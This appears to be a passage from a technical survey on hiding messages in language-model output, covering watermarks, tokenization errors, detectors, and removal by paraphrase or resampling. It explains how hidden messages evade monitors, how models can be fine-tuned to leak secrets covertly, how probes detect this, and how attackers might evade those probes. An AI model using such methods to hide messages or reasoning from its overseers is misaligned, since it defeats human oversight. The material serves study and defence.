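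### Undetectable watermarks

SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities only on average over keys, and a company may use the same key for a long time. With one key, someone who asks 100 times for the word after "The weather today is" may get "cold" nearly every time instead of about 30 times, and could detect the watermark this way without having the key. Distribution-preserving schemes such as Discop avoid this by using new random numbers for every token, but the receiver has to know which numbers go with which token.

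In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard. Nobody without the key should be able to tell the marked model from the original with a realistic amount of computation, even after sending it many prompts of their choice. This closely resembles Hopper and colleagues' black-box game. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's method takes its random numbers from the text itself:

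1. The program writes the opening of the answer by ordinary sampling. It adds up log₂(1/p) for the chosen tokens until the total is large enough, for example 128 bits.
2. It combines this opening with the key to produce pseudorandom numbers, and uses them to sample the tokens that follow.
3. The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries the possible places. For each one, it calculates the numbers and checks whether the later tokens fit them unusually well.

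Two answers to the same prompt almost never have the same opening, so the program almost never uses the same numbers twice. The numbers look random without the key, so the answers look like ordinary samples.

The method needs more text than SynthID-Text. The program can't mark anything until after the opening, which takes about 100 words at 1.30 bits per word, as in the weather sentence. At 0.16 bits per word, it takes 800, so many factual answers would end without a mark. The basic version is also fragile, because changing one word of the opening changes all the numbers that depend on it. Christ and Gunn later developed codes for undetectable watermarks that survive some random changes to the text.

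Christ, Gunn and Zamir also show that a user can remove any undetectable watermark by making a separate request for each token and supplying the text so far each time. With the method Christ, Gunn and Zamir propose, each answer is then too short to contain a complete opening, so the program samples every token normally.

An undetectable watermark is a form of steganography whose only hidden message is that the mark is present. In *Excuse me, sir? Your language model is leaking (information)* (2024), Zamir extended the method to carry any message the sender chooses. Anyone who controls the sampling software, such as a company, could use it to hide a user's number or a private message in answers that look like the model's normal output to anyone without the key.

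## Why the receiver may fail to read the message

To read a message hidden in token choices, the receiver's software has to repeat the sender's computation. At every step it needs the same prompt, the same earlier tokens and almost exactly the same probabilities. Any mistake carries over into the next step, so the receiver can lose the rest of the message even if nobody has tampered with the text.

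### One word, two sets of tokens

The sender's model writes tokens, but the receiver gets only text and has to split it back into tokens with a tokenizer, a program that follows fixed rules. The model draws one token at a time and sometimes splits a word differently than the tokenizer would. For example, it can write "any" and then "where", although the tokenizer has a single token for "anywhere".

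Suppose Alice uses arithmetic coding to hide the bits 1101, which are 0.8125 when read as a binary fraction, after the words "You can sit". The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. "Anywhere" has the interval from 0 to 0.4, "here" from 0.4 to 0.8 and "any" from 0.8 to 1. The program writes "any".
2. Stretching that interval turns the fraction into 0.0625. "Where" now has the interval from 0 to 0.1, so the program writes "where".
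3. Bob receives "You can sit anywhere". His tokenizer finds the single token "anywhere", with the interval from 0 to 0.4. Every fraction in that interval starts with 0, so he gets the first bit wrong.

Later words can't correct the mistake. Alice's fraction lies 62.5 percent of the way through her current interval. Even if Bob's model made identical predictions from here on, he would find the point 62.5 percent of the way through his own interval. That point is 0.25, which he would read as 0100. In practice, his model also sees different tokens, so its predictions differ slightly.

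Methods such as Discop, which use a new random number for each token, have a similar problem. Bob has counted one token where Alice wrote two, so he uses the wrong random number for every later token.

### How often the tokens differ

In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) generated 1,000 texts for each model and length, converted them to plain text and split them into tokens again. The table shows how many texts had different tokens the second time.

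| Tokens in the text | Llama 2 (English) | Swallow (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Llama 2's figures correspond to about one mismatch every 500 tokens, which is rare for any single token but a serious problem in a long text. When the researchers hid 128-bit messages with arithmetic coding, extraction failed for about 10 percent of the messages with Llama 2, 7 percent with Qwen2.5 and 5 percent with Swallow.

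Some mismatches disappear as the text continues. Swallow and Qwen2.5 often write one character as several byte tokens, and the text looks wrong only until the model writes the last byte. With Swallow, 82 percent of the tokens that caused a mismatch when written no longer did so in the finished text, compared with 88 percent for Qwen2.5 and only 9 percent for Llama 2.

The failure rate also depends on the test. Qi and colleagues, who developed STEAD, found that Discop without any repair for tokenization recovered 95.5 percent of messages with Qwen2.5 and 97.5 percent with a DeepSeek model. Their texts had 512 tokens, and Yan and Murawaki's figures would imply far more failures at that length. The language may explain part of the gap, since Qi and colleagues prompted the models with English film reviews.

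### Removing or grouping ambiguous tokens

Nozaki and Murawaki proposed the first repair in 2022. Their program removes candidates until none is the beginning of another, so "any" and "anywhere" can't both remain. Bob then doesn't need a tokenizer, because only one candidate can match the next stretch of text. But short words often begin longer ones, as "a" begins "and" and "after", so the program has to drop many good candidates. A 2023 refinement, MWIS, keeps the set of candidates with the highest total probability in which none is the beginning of another.

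SyncPool (2025) keeps all the candidates but puts "any" and "anywhere" in one group. The message determines the group, and a shared random number determines the token within it. Bob recognises the group from the text and uses the random number to tell which token Alice's model wrote. The probabilities stay the same, but the choice within a group carries no hidden bits.

Yan and Murawaki's fix, stepwise verification, tests each candidate by adding it to the text so far and running the tokenizer on the result. For example, "any" passes after "You can sit", but "where" then fails because the tokenizer would merge it with "any", so the sender's program removes it. Bob's program removes the same candidates.

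| Repair | Choices after "You can sit" | Most bits this choice can hide | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | anywhere 0.4, here 0.4, any 0.2 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Removing "any" | anywhere 0.5, here 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| SyncPool | any or anywhere 0.6, here 0.4 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Stepwise verification | anywhere 0.4, here 0.4, any 0.2 | 1.52 | 0 |

Stepwise verification adds divergence at the next word. Removing "where" after "any" adds 0.15 bits, but the model writes "any" only one time in five, so the average increase is 0.03 bits. The method also removes tokens whose mismatch would have disappeared later. For example, an emoji that takes several byte tokens would presumably never appear, because its first byte would fail the test.

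Yan and Murawaki compared the repairs on 128-bit messages. These are results for texts that carried 2 to 3 bits per token.

| Repair | Perplexity | KL divergence | Detector accuracy | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozaki and Murawaki | 17.7 | 1.005 | 94% | 1.6 |
| MWIS | 9.1 | 0.138 | 78% | 6.3 |
| SyncPool | 10.7 | 0.154 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Stepwise verification | 8.7 | 0.070 | 77% | 5.4 |

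In theory SyncPool adds no divergence, so its divergence of 0.154 may come from how the researchers combined it with arithmetic coding. At 3 to 4 bits per token, SyncPool produced too few texts for a comparison. Stepwise verification still had the lowest divergence in that range, but the detector was 85 percent accurate against it, compared with 80 percent against MWIS.

The survey by Yan and colleagues reports that SyncPool's capacity falls to zero when it uses the model's entire vocabulary. This is probably because a full vocabulary contains very short tokens, such as a single space, which begins nearly every token that starts a new word. Almost all tokens would then fall into one group, leaving no choice between groups to encode the message. SyncPool can still work with a truncated vocabulary, but its output then matches only that of a model that truncates in the same way.

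*ReTokSync* (2026) lets mismatches happen but limits the errors they cause. After each token, Alice's program works out how Bob would divide the text so far. If his tokens differ from hers, the program switches to his tokens and to the result he would have decoded from them, then continues from there. Steps without a mismatch are unchanged. Bob may still misread the bits around a mismatch, so the survey lists the method as preserving the probabilities but not guaranteeing correct extraction. Error correction could repair those few bits.

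Mismatches also weaken watermarks, because the detector calculates its scores from the wrong tokens. To address this, Yan and Murawaki's program waits a few tokens after a mismatch appears and, if it persists, goes back and draws a different token. This takes less computation than checking every candidate, and a watermark can be detected without knowing which candidates were available.

### Small differences between machines

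Bob can have the right model and the right tokens and still compute slightly different probabilities from the sender's. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and different graphics cards or software versions may perform them in different orders.

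With arithmetic coding, a tiny difference in probabilities at the start can spoil everything after the first few bits. Suppose the boundary between "sunny" and "cold" is at 0.6 on Alice's computer and 0.6001 on Bob's. Alice hides the fraction 0.6875 and writes "cold". If all the later predictions match, Bob decodes about 0.68758, which is correct in the first 13 binary places and wrong in the fourteenth. Rounding the probabilities coarsely would remove most such differences, but not when the two values fall on either side of a rounding point.

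Discop is less sensitive, since the shifted boundary matters only if one of its two numbers falls between 0.6 and 0.6001, which would happen about once in 5,000 tokens. Bob may then think that a token carries no bit, which would shift every later bit by one place.

Hosted models are a greater risk because neither side controls the hardware. According to the survey, Atil and colleagues (2025) reported that the next-token probabilities of hosted models can change even when the model and prompt stay the same. This is a particular problem for schemes that work through a company's interface, such as Pang and Bai's. The survey lists the problem as an open challenge but doesn't estimate how many messages it makes unreadable. Alice and Bob can reduce the risk by running identical software on identical machines, but this would be hard for them to arrange as prisoners.

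### Agreeing on the prompt

The receiver also needs the sender's prompt, because it affects every probability the model assigns. If Alice prompts her model for a letter about gardening and Bob prompts his for one about football, Bob will decode random bits.

Alice and Bob could agree on one prompt in advance, but then every letter would be on the same kind of subject. Yan and colleagues point out that sending a new prompt each time opens another channel, which Alice and Bob also have to protect. A list of 16 prompts would be a compromise. Bob could try them all and keep the result that ends with a 20-bit check value derived from the key. The chance that at least one of the 15 wrong prompts would also produce that value is about 1 in 70,000.

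They could also use the previous letter as the prompt, which needs no extra message. But if the warden changes a word in one letter, Bob may be unable to read the next one either.

### What one changed word does

A model predicts text well because it uses all the preceding text. Suppose a story begins with Clara packing a red suitcase. Two pages later, the model gives "suitcase" a high probability after "Clara opened her", which keeps the story consistent. If the warden changes the first "suitcase" to "bag", the later probability falls and the intervals move, so the edit can also corrupt the part of the message hidden two pages later.

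When the model bases each prediction on all the earlier text, only the predictions before the first edit stay intact. If the edits fall at random places, that leaves about half of the predictions after one edit, a third after two and a quarter after three. Yan and colleagues, who developed the anchored sliding window, measured 49, 34 and 24 percent after deleting one, two and three tokens.

An earlier method, WinStega (2025), limits the damage from an edit by showing the model only the latest tokens. With a window of ten tokens, an edit affects only the next ten predictions. But the window also cuts off the prompt, which makes the writing much worse.

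The anchored sliding window always includes the prompt. This is safe because Alice and Bob both have the prompt and the warden can't edit it. The bridge replacing the missing text can be a note such as "[CONTEXT TRUNCATED]", but eight trained vectors work better. Each vector is a list of numbers that the model processes like a token, although it stands for no word. The researchers trained the vectors to make the model's predictions with the short window as close as possible to its predictions with the full text.

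The test of the method used 500 questions, which Qwen2.5-7B answered in up to 512 tokens each. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after three tokens were replaced, and the accuracy of a BERT detector before any edits.

| Latest tokens in view | Unchanged predictions, WinStega | Unchanged predictions, anchored window | Detector accuracy, WinStega | Detector accuracy, anchored window |
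|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 95.5% | 74.5% |
| 30 | 73% | 84% | 93.0% | 69.5% |
| 50 | 58% | 75% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| All | 25% | 25% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Deleting or inserting three tokens gave almost the same shares. WinStega does worse partly because one of its rules uses the entropy of earlier tokens, which depends on text outside the window.

A longer window makes the text harder to detect but easier to damage. Human judges also found the text less fluent when the window was short. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave ordinary model output 3.12 and stegotext with the full context 3.04. With a 30-token window, the anchored version scored 2.56 and WinStega 1.88.

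The receiver can read a bit incorrectly even when the model's prediction is unchanged. Arithmetic coding carries its interval from one token to the next, so ten wrong predictions can still corrupt the rest of the message. The window helps fully only with a code that can restart after an error.

### STEAD fills in several words at once

A diffusion language model, the kind STEAD uses, starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, anywhere in the text, until none are left. Within one step, it chooses each token independently of the others. At the next step, it uses all the tokens filled in so far as context.

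STEAD uses this independence to store the same bits in several places:

1. Alice and Bob's key decides which blanks the model fills at each step.
2. If a step fills at least three blanks, and each offers enough choice, the program hides the same bits in all of them. It uses shared random numbers, much as Discop does, so the model's probabilities stay the same.
3. In all other steps, the random numbers alone choose the tokens.
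4. Bob repeats the steps on the text he received and takes a majority vote wherever a step carries bits.
5. Once he knows the bits, he can calculate which tokens Alice's program must have written. He restores any that the warden changed before he goes on, so the next step starts from the right text.

If the warden has inserted or deleted words, Bob's program also searches the neighbouring positions for a token that fits.

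In Qi and colleagues' tests with 512-token texts, STEAD recovered 99.5 percent of messages when Bob had to divide unedited text into tokens himself. After ten insertions, extraction was 82.6 percent correct. In another test, when the researchers replaced 10 percent of the tokens, inserted three and deleted three, Bob recovered 83.4 percent of the hidden bits correctly, got 0.8 percent wrong and lost the rest. When they replaced one word in ten with a synonym, he recovered more than 80 percent.

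Neither repetition nor the diffusion model achieves this alone. The researchers ran Discop on an ordinary model with 20 copies of every bit, and the same mixture of edits left only 2.6 percent of the bits correct. On the diffusion model without STEAD's corrections, Discop recovered no complete messages, even from unedited text.

STEAD's formal guarantee is much weaker than its test results. Some steps store their bits in only three places, so the proof covers at most one changed token in a 512-token text. Recovering 83 percent of the bits also isn't enough for a password or an encryption key unless Alice adds further error correction.

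STEAD also has low capacity. With the full vocabulary, it hides 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, about 1 percent of the available entropy. A 128-bit key would take about 1,520 tokens, compared with roughly 190 for list decoding with Llama 3. If the model samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90 percent, the capacity falls to 33 bits per 1,000 tokens. In one count, an average text had about 20 steps suitable for hiding bits, which covered about 65 of its 512 positions.

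Filling blanks independently within a step can also make the prose worse. If the model fills both blanks in "She flew to ___ ___" at once, it may combine "Los" with "York". Three detectors did no better than chance at telling STEAD's output from the diffusion model's normal output, but one of the sample texts contains the awkward phrase "completely normal for watching videos or content that affected you to be cared for".

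## How hidden messages are detected and removed

A warden who suspects hidden messages can try to detect them, which researchers call steganalysis. He can also alter every text before passing it on, to destroy any hidden message even if he never detects it.

### What the warden has to work with

A detector gives each text a score, and the warden flags every text that scores above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of stegotexts he flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent texts he flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

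Someone checking text for hidden messages can look for a scheme's particular trace, such as tag characters, if he knows the scheme. This takes no training and can work on the first text he sees, but it fails against other schemes. If he has samples of stegotext (text with hidden messages), he can train a classifier to tell them from innocent text without understanding how the scheme works.

An observer who has the sender's model can compute the probability of every token and generate as much ordinary text as they need for comparison. Even then, they can't use the token choices to detect a message if the hiding method preserves the model's probability distribution.

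The hardest case is a single text from an unknown source. All he can do is judge whether it looks like ordinary writing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and one text in 1,000 carries a hidden message. Of 100,000 texts, 100 contain one, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 innocent texts, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are correct.

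| Share of texts with a hidden message | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusion alarms in 2000, and Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, apply his argument to hidden messages. Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of stegotexts and innocent texts, as in the first row. The 2021 paper *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* claims to offer the first solution for the realistic case in which innocent texts outnumber stegotexts.

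If one text in 1,000 is a stegotext, a program that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. The detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent for half its alarms to be correct. The warden could run a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged texts. If the two detectors made independent mistakes, this would raise the share of correct alarms from 2 to 27 percent, but detectors trained on similar texts probably make many of the same mistakes.

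More text from the same writer also helps the warden detect hidden messages. In Cachin's one-bit weather scheme, a word other than "sunny" is 1.25 times as likely in stegotext as in innocent text. If the warden starts with a suspicion of 1 in 1,000, one such word raises it to only about 1 in 800. He would need about 340 sentences, on average, to raise it to 1 in 2.

### Trained detectors

A neural classifier converts the words of a text into lists of numbers and uses them to calculate the probability that the text is stegotext. It is trained on labelled examples. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) collects published results by scheme and payload. The table shows the accuracy of one such classifier, TS-RNN, which reads a text word by word. The fixed bins in the table come from Fang and colleagues, and the Huffman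 code comes from RNN-Stega.

| Scheme and type of text | 1 bit per word | 2 bits per word | 3 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins, tweets | 79.1% | 85.0% | 92.4% |
| Fixed bins, film reviews | 91.0% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Fixed bins, news | 91.5% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Huffman code, tweets | 90.4% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| Huffman code, film reviews | 94.7% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

A larger payload makes text generated with fixed bins easier to detect, because more bins leave fewer suitable words in each. But it makes film reviews generated with the Huffman code slightly harder to detect. This is probably because RNN-Stega, which uses that code, chooses from only the most probable words when it hides few bits, so its text is more predictable than a person's. When it hides more bits, it chooses from more words, which makes the text less predictable.

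Later detectors use large language models. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B to answer whether a given sentence contains a hidden message. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The addition had 4.2 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the original model.

They generated the stegotexts with copies of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, news and tweets. One of the three hiding schemes they used was ADG, which sorts tokens into groups of nearly equal total probability, much as Cachin's one-bit scheme does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who developed ADG, claim "nearly perfect security" for it in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021). The table compares the accuracy of the best of seven older detectors with that of the fine-tuned Llama.

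| Type of text | Arithmetic coding: older / Llama | Huffman code: older / Llama | ADG: older / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 74% / 89% | 82% / 91% | 73% / 89% |
| News | 71% / 88% | 79% / 90% | 72% / 88% |
| Tweets | 68% / 79% | 72% / 82% | 67% / 78% |

Without fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy was between 49 and 54 percent, about chance. ChatGPT reached between 49 and 70 percent after seeing 32 examples in its prompt. Tweets were the hardest to classify, partly because they averaged only 11 tokens. The fine-tuned models were less than 80 percent accurate on sentences of fewer than 10 tokens, at least 90 percent accurate on those above 20, and 100 percent accurate on those above 70.

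*Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) describes two ways to detect hidden messages with a fine-tuned model. The model can answer in words, as in Bai and colleagues' method, or a small added layer can turn the model's internal numbers into a probability that the text contains a hidden message.

### What the accuracy figures measure

In Bai and colleagues' tests, people wrote the ordinary texts and a model wrote the ones containing hidden messages, so a detector could score well just by recognising machine-written text.

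Discop's output has zero divergence from that of its model, but a detector can still distinguish it from human writing. Bai and colleagues trained a general version of their detector on a mixture of datasets, and it distinguished Discop's film reviews from human ones with 85 percent accuracy. It flagged 761 of 999 Discop reviews and 53 of 1,000 human reviews.

The result doesn't contradict Discop's proof, because the test compared stegotext with human writing, not with the model's ordinary output. The detector would probably have flagged reviews with no hidden message from the same model about as often. Such a detector can help a warden who expects letters written by people, but it's no help to one who monitors a chatbot, because a machine writes every answer. For the same reason, the 89 percent accuracy against ADG doesn't show how much ADG itself made the text detectable.

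*OD-Stega* (2024) changes the model's probabilities to hide more bits, up to a limit the sender chooses on the divergence from the original probabilities. When that limit was below 0.01, each of three detectors missed more than half of the texts with hidden messages. As the limit approached zero, the detectors flagged these texts about as often as ordinary text from the model.

Detectors' scores on the usual tests may not apply to current chatbots for other reasons too. According to Wang and colleagues, nearly 90 percent of studies use tweets, film reviews or news. In Bai and colleagues' film and news datasets, GPT-2 wrote the stegotexts, which averaged 24 to 28 tokens. Current models make fewer mistakes that could reveal a stegotext, but their longer answers contain more evidence, so the old scores could be too high or too low. Accuracy also varies by subject, with the general detector wrongly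 flagging 5.3 percent of human film reviews but 12.4 percent of human news texts.

A detector that does no better than chance can also be misleading, because newer detectors may catch a scheme that older ones miss. The five detectors that Yan and colleagues list as most often used to evaluate new hiding schemes all date from 2019 or 2020. Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the best older detector against arithmetic coding on film reviews.

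Dimgba and Williams used longer answers from newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and compared them with innocent answers from the same models. They took 104 answers and made three versions of each with a hidden message:

- One version used the ranks of tokens to carry one bit per token.
- Another replaced words with synonyms and carried one to four bits in total.
- The third contained eight bits in zero-width characters.

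The detector combined 17 measurements, such as the average probability that two other models gave the tokens. When it compared a randomly chosen altered answer with a randomly chosen unaltered one, it scored the altered answer higher 98.6 percent of the time if the message was hidden using token ranks, but only 72.5 percent of the time if it was hidden using synonyms. A separate program that looked for suspicious characters found all the zero-width characters.

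The detector's overall score was 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. That is only slightly better than the 0.86 it would have scored by flagging every text, because three quarters of the test texts carried a message.

For a model's own reasoning, where innocent samples are hard to get, Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the "steganographic gap", which is how much more useful a text is to someone who can decode it than to someone who can't. They argue that this can detect even perfectly secure steganography, which neither classical tests nor language models that simply judge a text can detect. The method requires more than the text itself because it measures what the hidden information helps the receiver do.

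### Traces of rounding in "provably secure" text

Cao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Breaking the "Provable Security"*, use the rounding in real software to detect text generated with arithmetic coding and Meteor. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, summarises their attack as looking for missing low-probability tokens, which rounding has removed.

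A model gives nearly every token in its vocabulary some small probability. Shen and colleagues used 26 binary places, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into about 67 million steps. A token whose interval is narrower than one step can end up with no interval, in which case the sender's program never writes it.

Suppose the tokens that this coder never produces have a combined probability of 0.1 percent. Ordinary sampling would produce one about once in every 1,000 tokens, so only about 5 percent of innocent 3,000-token texts would contain none, compared with all stegotexts. Finding even one such token would show that this coder did not write the text. To use this test, the warden needs a lot of text and access to the model to identify the tokens.

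More precise arithmetic makes the test much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tokens narrower than one step can have a combined probability of at most 0.15 percent at 26 binary places, and 0.0023 percent at 32. In the second case, ordinary text would contain such a token at most once in about 43,000 tokens. (Coarser rounding within a narrow range would make the trace stronger.)

Jiang replies that the coder that maps bits to tokens causes the problem, not the methods that repair tokenization, and that a better coder could fix it. The attack is therefore evidence against particular software, not against the mathematics. But the warden reads the software's output, so a security proof protects the sender only if her program implements the proven method closely enough.

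### Looking inside the model

An attacker can fine-tune a model to take private information from its prompts and hide it in ordinary-looking answers. An institution that runs the model on its own servers could then publish its secrets without noticing. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines whether this hiding can be detected from the model's internal calculations.

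Some researchers argue that statistics on the output aren't enough to detect hidden messages, because any fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities. In one of their calculations, hiding ten bits per token needs a divergence of only 0.038 bits. That figure is unrealistically low because the calculation assumes that the token the model has to write is always its second choice, with a probability of 30 percent. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, and the second choice can stand for only one of them. The general argument still holds, since a change in the output doesn't show whether its cause was harmless.

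Westphal and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a piece of information from the numbers inside a model as it writes. They put 1,000 different four-letter secrets in prompts of a kind the models had not seen in training, then trained the probes to predict the hidden bits at different layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation.

For most encodings, probes on the last layer predicted 95 to 100 percent of the bits correctly in tampered models, compared with about 60 percent in the original models. A second type of probe predicted the secret itself, so the defender didn't need to know how the model encoded it. This probe also did better on the tampered models, although the difference was less clear for a fully retrained version of Ministral-8B.

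When the models were trained on ordinary instructions as well as on hiding secrets, the first type of probe still got at least 96 percent of the bits right in 15 of 16 configurations. The researchers built a control in which nobody could recover the secret from the output. In that control, the first type of probe detected tampering in only three of eight cases, but the second still worked on every model except the fully retrained Ministral.

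This evidence is promising, but it comes from two models with 8 billion parameters each. The defender needs access to the model's internal numbers, an untampered copy for comparison and some idea of what information might leak. Customers who use a model through a company's interface normally have no access to those numbers. Westphal and colleagues warn that an attacker might train a model to avoid such probes. Dimgba and Williams cite 2026 work, also led by Westphal, that demonstrates such evasion and investigates when detection can be restored.

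### Removal with and without a detector

A warden who alters every text doesn't have to detect hidden messages, so false alarms are not a problem. However, he also alters every innocent text. He can limit the damage by altering only the texts a detector flags, but then he lets through every message the detector misses.

Dimgba and Williams tested both approaches on their 104 answers. They deleted zero-width characters and had a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, rewrite answers that might contain the other two kinds of message. They set the sensitive detector's threshold to balance missed messages against false alarms, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent with the strict detector. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind did not arrive complete.

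| | Every answer altered | Only answers flagged by a sensitive detector | Only answers flagged by a strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in token ranks | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages in synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Messages in zero-width characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Innocent answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting destroyed nearly all the synonym messages, but it was almost useless when applied only to answers the strict detector flagged, because the detector missed 103 of the messages. A better rewriting model wouldn't have helped, since the missed messages were never rewritten. Even the strict detector would raise mostly false alarms if messages were rare. If one answer in 1,000 contained a token-rank message, only about 5 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct.

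Rewriting left no measurable trace of the token-rank messages. Of the 946 bits the decoder still returned, 469 were correct, about as many as guessing would give. Rewriting with some randomness was no better at removing messages than always choosing the most probable words, since synonym messages survived 10 of 312 random rewrites.

In a smaller test with 48 answers, the sender could switch between token ranks and synonyms after a failure. The number of bits that arrived in complete messages rose from 10 per round to 19 or 20. The improvement came from a few answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

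### The cost to meaning

The sensitive detector in the smaller test sent 16 of the 48 answers with no hidden message for rewriting. The rewritten answers averaged 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, and the lowest scored 0.90. The total length of all 48 answers grew by about 7 percent, so the 16 that changed must have grown by roughly a fifth.

These scores are weak evidence that the meaning survived. The model that rewrote the answers also measured their similarity, and nobody checked the facts. A sentence can lose the word "not" and still score as very similar. That could be dangerous in instructions for taking medicine, even if it could be harmless in a film review. Code is also poorly suited to rewriting because a small change can break it.

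### Comparing the ways to remove a message

The table compares five measures against hidden messages. The mildest is canonical formatting, which puts every text into one standard form, with ordinary spaces, one spelling of each word and one kind of bullet. The most drastic is resampling, in which another model writes a new answer.

| Measure | Messages it removes | Messages that can survive | Cost to the text |
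|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical formatting | Invisible characters, alternative spaces, look-alike letters, Markdown choices | Most word choices, initials, order, meaning | Little in English, but can damage other scripts and emoji |
| Sorting lists | Order of the items | Choice of items and wording | None if the order is free, but ruins a recipe or a ranking |
| Paraphrase | Most codes in tokens, synonyms, initials and word lengths | Facts, names and general meaning | Exact wording, nuance and sometimes facts |
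| Translation into another language and back | Largely the same as paraphrase | Largely the same as paraphrase | Possible further errors, especially in idioms |
| Resampling by another model | Everything the second model doesn't see | Anything the second model receives and passes on | The first model's work |

Formatting and sorting completely remove the kinds of hidden messages they target but leave other kinds intact. In Raz and colleagues' tests, for example, messages hidden in GPT-2's token choices nearly always survived the removal of special characters.

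Paraphrasing works against many more schemes. It is less reliable against messages hidden in the meaning of sentences, but it still greatly reduces how much they can carry. Suppose each of the 25 sentences in a 500-word answer carries one bit, and 91.6 percent of the bits survive paraphrasing, as in one of Perry and colleagues' tests. Even the best error-correcting code would then get only about 14 bits through, which is far too few for an encryption key but enough to pick one of 16,000 prepared messages.

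Han and colleagues found that translation weakens SynthID-Text's watermark, which is the closest evidence on whether translation removes hidden messages. A message encoded in the choice of facts would probably survive, because a good translation keeps the facts.

Resampling, which replaces the first model's answer with one from a second model, gives the strongest guarantee against hidden messages if the second model sees only the original question. No message hidden in the first answer can then reach the receiver, whatever scheme the sender used. But the warden gains nothing from using the first model, because any useful work it did is lost too.

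A compromise is to give the second model only a short summary of the first answer, which limits how much hidden information can reach the final answer. A summary chosen from 1,000 standard statements can carry at most 10 bits, however long the final answer is. A freely written summary of 100 words could carry much more, for example through its choice and order of facts. This approach also requires a second model the warden can trust, since that model could hide a message of its own.
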